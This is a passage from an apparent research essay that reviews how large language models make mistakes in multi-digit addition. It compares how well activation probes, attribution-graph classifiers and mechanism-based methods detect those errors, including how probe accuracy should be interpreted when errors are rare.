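| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes on 100-digit numbers, the longest in *AI-rithmetic*. Twenty sums are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 14%, but the results on longer numbers suggest the true rate is far lower. A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 close carries. Even if every mistake by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were a close carry error, $p$ would be below 0.1% for both. A model that followed the lookahead rule as written would get a 100-digit sum right less than 1% of the time. The rule describes models that write the answer immediately, from left to right, but a model that reasons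 first can work through the columns from the right.

We don't know whether the remaining mistakes are of the same two kinds. The seven wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differ from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits, and Mohsenvand doesn't classify them. A single wrong digit could be a carry error, and hundreds of wrong digits could come from misalignment or from a digit lost while copying. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors occurred because it ran out of tokens before finishing. Gemma 4 31B would be a better model for a follow-up. It gave 20 wrong sums without running out of tokens, and its weights are public, so researchers could both classify its errors and examine its internal computations.

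Two other 2026 studies suggest that mechanisms found in immediate answers may not carry over to models that reason first. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7% of four-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, and 72.8% when it counted from 1 to 100 before answering. The count has no information about the problem, so the model must have used the extra tokens for hidden computation, unlike GPT-3.5 with extra spaces. Gemini 3 Flash, which started at 96.0%, gained only one percentage point. The figure for Claude may be affected by which replies could be scored.

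Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries inside Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as it worked through additions in writing. Probes could read the carries from its activations. But when Dalton replaced the activations just before a column's calculation with those from a sum with the opposite carry, the model never gave the expected answer in 64 attempts. A more elaborate method of swapping the carry worked 12.5% of the time. Blocking the model's attention to what it had written about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to randomly chosen statements did. For a model like this, a carry error might be easier to trace in the written steps than in the internal signals the accounts describe.

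## Is reading an error from activations the same as predicting it?

The lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues marks 246 + 155 as risky from its tens digits alone. Another way to find errors is to run the model on 246 + 155 and use a probe to estimate from the model's activations whether the answer will be wrong. The rule is a function of the operands $a$ and $b$, whereas the probe is a function of $h(a,b)$, the model's activations on the sum $a+b$.

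A probe can flag an error in a sum only if we run the model on that sum. People sometimes call this prediction because the probe can flag the error before the model has written a digit. To list every failure among the 320,400 sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000, we would have to run the model on all of them, and then we could just check the answers. The support that Nikankin and colleagues calculated from heuristic neurons has the same limitation.

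### A probe for wrong hundreds digits

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied such probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, which is also the source of the earlier error counts for Gemma 2 2B IT. They gave the model three-digit sums and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. The probes cover only the hundreds digit, which was wrong in all but one of the model's failures.

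Two probes were trained on 70% of a set of 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong. One probe read the digit the model was about to write, and the other read the correct digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. Since about half the sums were failures, the second probe must have found the correct digit in roughly 80% or more of them.

The second probe might have been doing the addition itself. To check, the researchers trained probes at layer 5, which could read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy but not the answer's digit. They concluded that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the second probe refines.

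They then built five error detectors. Some flag a sum when the two digit probes disagree, and another is a small neural network trained directly on whether the model was right. Most reached over 90% accuracy in the late layers, and the best reached about 95%. Results were similar for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model that splits numbers into tokens differently. In the early layers, the detectors did little better than chance, so they work well only after the model has done most of the computation that produces the first digit.

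Sun, Stolfo and Sachan ran Gemma on nearly every sum in the range to collect enough errors. So they had a list of its failures before they trained a probe, and the probe could add nothing to that list.

### What does 95% accuracy mean when errors are rare?

On a balanced test set, where half the answers are wrong, guessing is right 50% of the time. In ordinary use, Gemma 2 2B IT gets only 1.04% of these sums wrong, so predicting that it never fails would be right for 99% of them. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of the correct sums and 95% of the wrong ones would flag about 3,160 of the 3,329 failures over the whole range. It would also flag about 15,800 correct sums, so only one flag in six would be a real error.

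The lookahead rule, which flags 32,400 of the 320,400 sums, would be a useful baseline. If the flagged sums included all of Gemma's failures, the rule would wrongly flag about 9% of the correct sums. It would then score about 95% on balanced data, as high as the best probes, without running the model. If the flagged sums included only 60% of the failures, it would score about 75%. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan don't report how the failures divide by tens digits, so we can't tell how much their probes improve on a rule that uses only the operands.

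The same caution applies to the correctness probe that Wen and colleagues trained on Qwen3-4B. At the fifth digit of the answer, the probe was 82.41% accurate on balanced data. Across all positions, the model gets 86.26% of its digits right, so assuming every digit is correct would be more than 82.41% accurate in ordinary use.

The probe's accuracy in use may differ from 82.41%, because that figure is the average of its accuracy on correct digits and its accuracy on wrong ones. Those two accuracies aren't published, so the table shows three invented pairs that average 82.41%. For all three, we assume that 13.74% of digits are wrong.

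| Correct digits passed | Wrong digits flagged | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy in use | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.4% | 72.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% | 60% |
| 82.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 43% |
| 72.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 35% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the modest score to the lack of a sharp boundary between correct and wrong states. The type of probe may also matter, because a linear probe can read each of two digits well and still be unable to represent whether they differ. The same kind of probe read the model's digit with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%, so comparing the two readings might have caught more errors.

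### From plain sums to word problems

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also tested their detectors on addition problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Gemma got roughly half of the 685 steps wrong. Detectors trained only on plain sums correctly classified about 85% of the steps as right or wrong, and detectors trained on the word problems did about as well.

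This is good evidence that the probes carry over to a new context, though the equations closely resemble the training sums. When Gemma wrote its steps in free text, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%. The balanced data again makes a detector look more useful than it would be in normal use, where 94.1% of the correctly formatted steps were right. At that rate, if a detector were 85% accurate on both correct and incorrect steps, about a quarter of the steps it flagged would be incorrect.

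The researchers next used a detector to decide when the model should redo a step. The detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of these were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a remark that it looked suspicious and had the model calculate it again. This fixed 21 of the 178 errors, or 11.8%, and left the 22 correct steps unchanged. A more forceful remark fixed 16 errors and made one correct step wrong. If half of the 685 steps were wrong, the detector missed about half of the errors, and redoing the flagged steps fixed only about 6% of all errors.

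Wen and colleagues tried a similar method as a baseline for their own carry-potential correction, and it lowered accuracy. In Gemma-3-4B, it fixed 17.6% of the wrong digits but changed 8.7% of the correct ones, so accuracy fell from 72.9% to 71.4%. They report a larger drop for Qwen3-4B, from 86.3% to 79.9%, but this doesn't fit their other figures, in which almost no digits changed. Their test was also harder, because the model had to redo one digit in the middle of a number.

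### Does knowing the mechanism make a better detector?

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compared a detector based on a model's internal computation with the model's own confidence. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work through expressions made of single-digit numbers, such as 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). For each written step, they traced which features influenced the output, using a method similar to the one Ameisen and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A classifier then judged the step from properties of the resulting graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

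They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUROC on arithmetic steps |
|---|---|
| Graph, after the step is written | 0.925 |
| Graph, before the step is written | 0.860 |
| Best confidence score, computed from all the logits | 0.765 |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.619 |
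| Small neural-network probe | 0.544 |

The second row comes closest to prediction, because the graph ends at the last token before the step begins. It still requires running the model on the whole problem up to that point. The probe's poor result may not apply to probes in general, because this one read activations averaged over the whole step, while Sun, Stolfo and Sachan read them at the equals sign.

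Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the errors, the graph method also flagged 37% of the correct steps, so about 3% of its flags would be real errors. It also transferred badly, with a classifier trained on GSM8K scoring 0.551 on the arithmetic steps, close to guessing.

The graph can help explain an error. In the expression above, Llama multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum in the parentheses. Zhao and colleagues found a strongly active feature associated with multiplication, and when they set it to zero, the model worked in the right order. But the classifier relies on statistical differences between graphs, not on an account of how Llama adds, so we can't use it to work out which expressions will fail.

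Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a known mechanism more directly. In one of their tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had identified internal variables for the comparisons. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they copy the value of one of these variables from that question into runs on questions the model answered correctly, and check whether the answers change as the mechanism implies. If they don't, the model probably isn't using its usual method on the new question.

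On questions like those used to develop the detectors, an ordinary probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907 for the mechanism-based method. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627 and the model's confidence scored 0.631, while the mechanism-based method reached 0.856. The mechanism-based method also did best in eight of their ten tests with altered inputs, across five tasks. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism helps detect errors on unfamiliar inputs. However, the method needs several extra runs for each question and can't be used to list in advance which prices the model will misjudge.

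### Comparisons with length, carries and confidence

No published study seems to have compared a forecast deduced from an arithmetic mechanism with simple predictors such as operand length or the number of carries. The two studies above compare their methods with the model's confidence, but only on inputs the model has already processed.

Work on other tasks suggests that comparing hidden states with simpler predictors could change how a result looks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested several ways to tell whether a model's GSM8K answer was right. Solution length gave an AUROC of 0.687, length combined with confidence gave 0.731, and hidden states alone gave 0.745, which is hardly better. Combining all of these gave 0.797, so the hidden states did add information. On a logic task, hidden states also improved on simple predictors. But when those predictors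 included proof depth and prompt length, the improvement on 599 fresh questions shrank to 0.032, too small to distinguish from chance.

A probe may also detect that a problem is hard rather than that something has gone wrong inside the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by comparing probes on a model's own activations with external probes. If a model's activations contained private information about its errors, probes on those activations should do better. On mathematics they had no consistent advantage, and on one set of word problems the external probes usually did better. A similar test for addition would train a probe on Phi-3's activations to flag Gemma's errors. If it worked as well as a probe on Gemma's activations, both would probably be detecting properties of the operands.

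Simple predictors also have limits. When Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B on addition, accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit numbers and lower on four- and six-digit numbers. But among sums of the same length, accuracy didn't always fall as the chain of carries got longer. The count of close carries that Bie and colleagues use might do better, and it also requires only the operands. A fair test of a mechanism would calculate all these predictors for the same sums before running the model, then compare how many failures each one catches when they all flag the same number of sums.

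### What a probe adds on untested inputs

A mechanism could support the claim that a model won't fail on a certain kind of input, while a probe supports the claim that if the model does fail, the probe will flag the error in time. A probe is useful when nobody knows the right answer, and it can be used without understanding how the model calculates. But it has to work on inputs unlike those used to train it, so untested inputs are a problem for the probe too.

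The evidence is mixed. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they did better than the models' stated confidence, but they generalized poorly to mathematical reasoning. Long reasoning may also make errors harder to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes on activations from before the model started reasoning had an AUROC of only 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its high reasoning setting. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 in the same test.

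Knowing how a model fails could help researchers choose inputs for testing a probe. The Gemma detectors learned from errors in the hundreds digit of three-digit sums. In large models, many errors on long numbers come from misaligned operands. Nobody has tested whether a probe trained on short sums would detect these errors.
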